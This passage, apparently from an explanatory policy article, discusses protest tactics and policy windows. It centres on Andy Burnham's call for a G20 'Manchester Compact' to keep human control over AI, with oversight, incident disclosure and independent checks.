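Some campaigners conclude that quiet persuasion is no longer enough. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer about Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand home insulation. Most of the public disliked the tactic, but her group found that the protests drew attention to insulation and that more moderate organisations then won policy changes. This matches Kingdon's account, in which attention helps people who already have a proposal. The researcher Anton Leicht argues that a broad movement on AI would push misguided proposals and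 confuse the debate. Rogers and Leicht may both be right, since officials under pressure tend to take up whatever proposal is most readily available, which may be a bad one.

### Burnham's call for an international agreement

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

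The G20 presidency is a policy window with a known date, which is rarer than one that opens after a viral post and more useful because officials have months to prepare a text. But a G20 agreement would have to include the United States and China, and Trump rejected new controls in September.

It is uncertain how much platforms influenced Burnham's decision. Coxon is British and his thread was widely reported, but Burnham also had the summer's incidents to respond to, and a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September. Britain had also held an AI summit in 2023, so a prime minister looking for an international role already had a precedent. Business Quarter, a British business magazine, reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British law. For now, Burnham's call places no new duty on AI companies in Britain.
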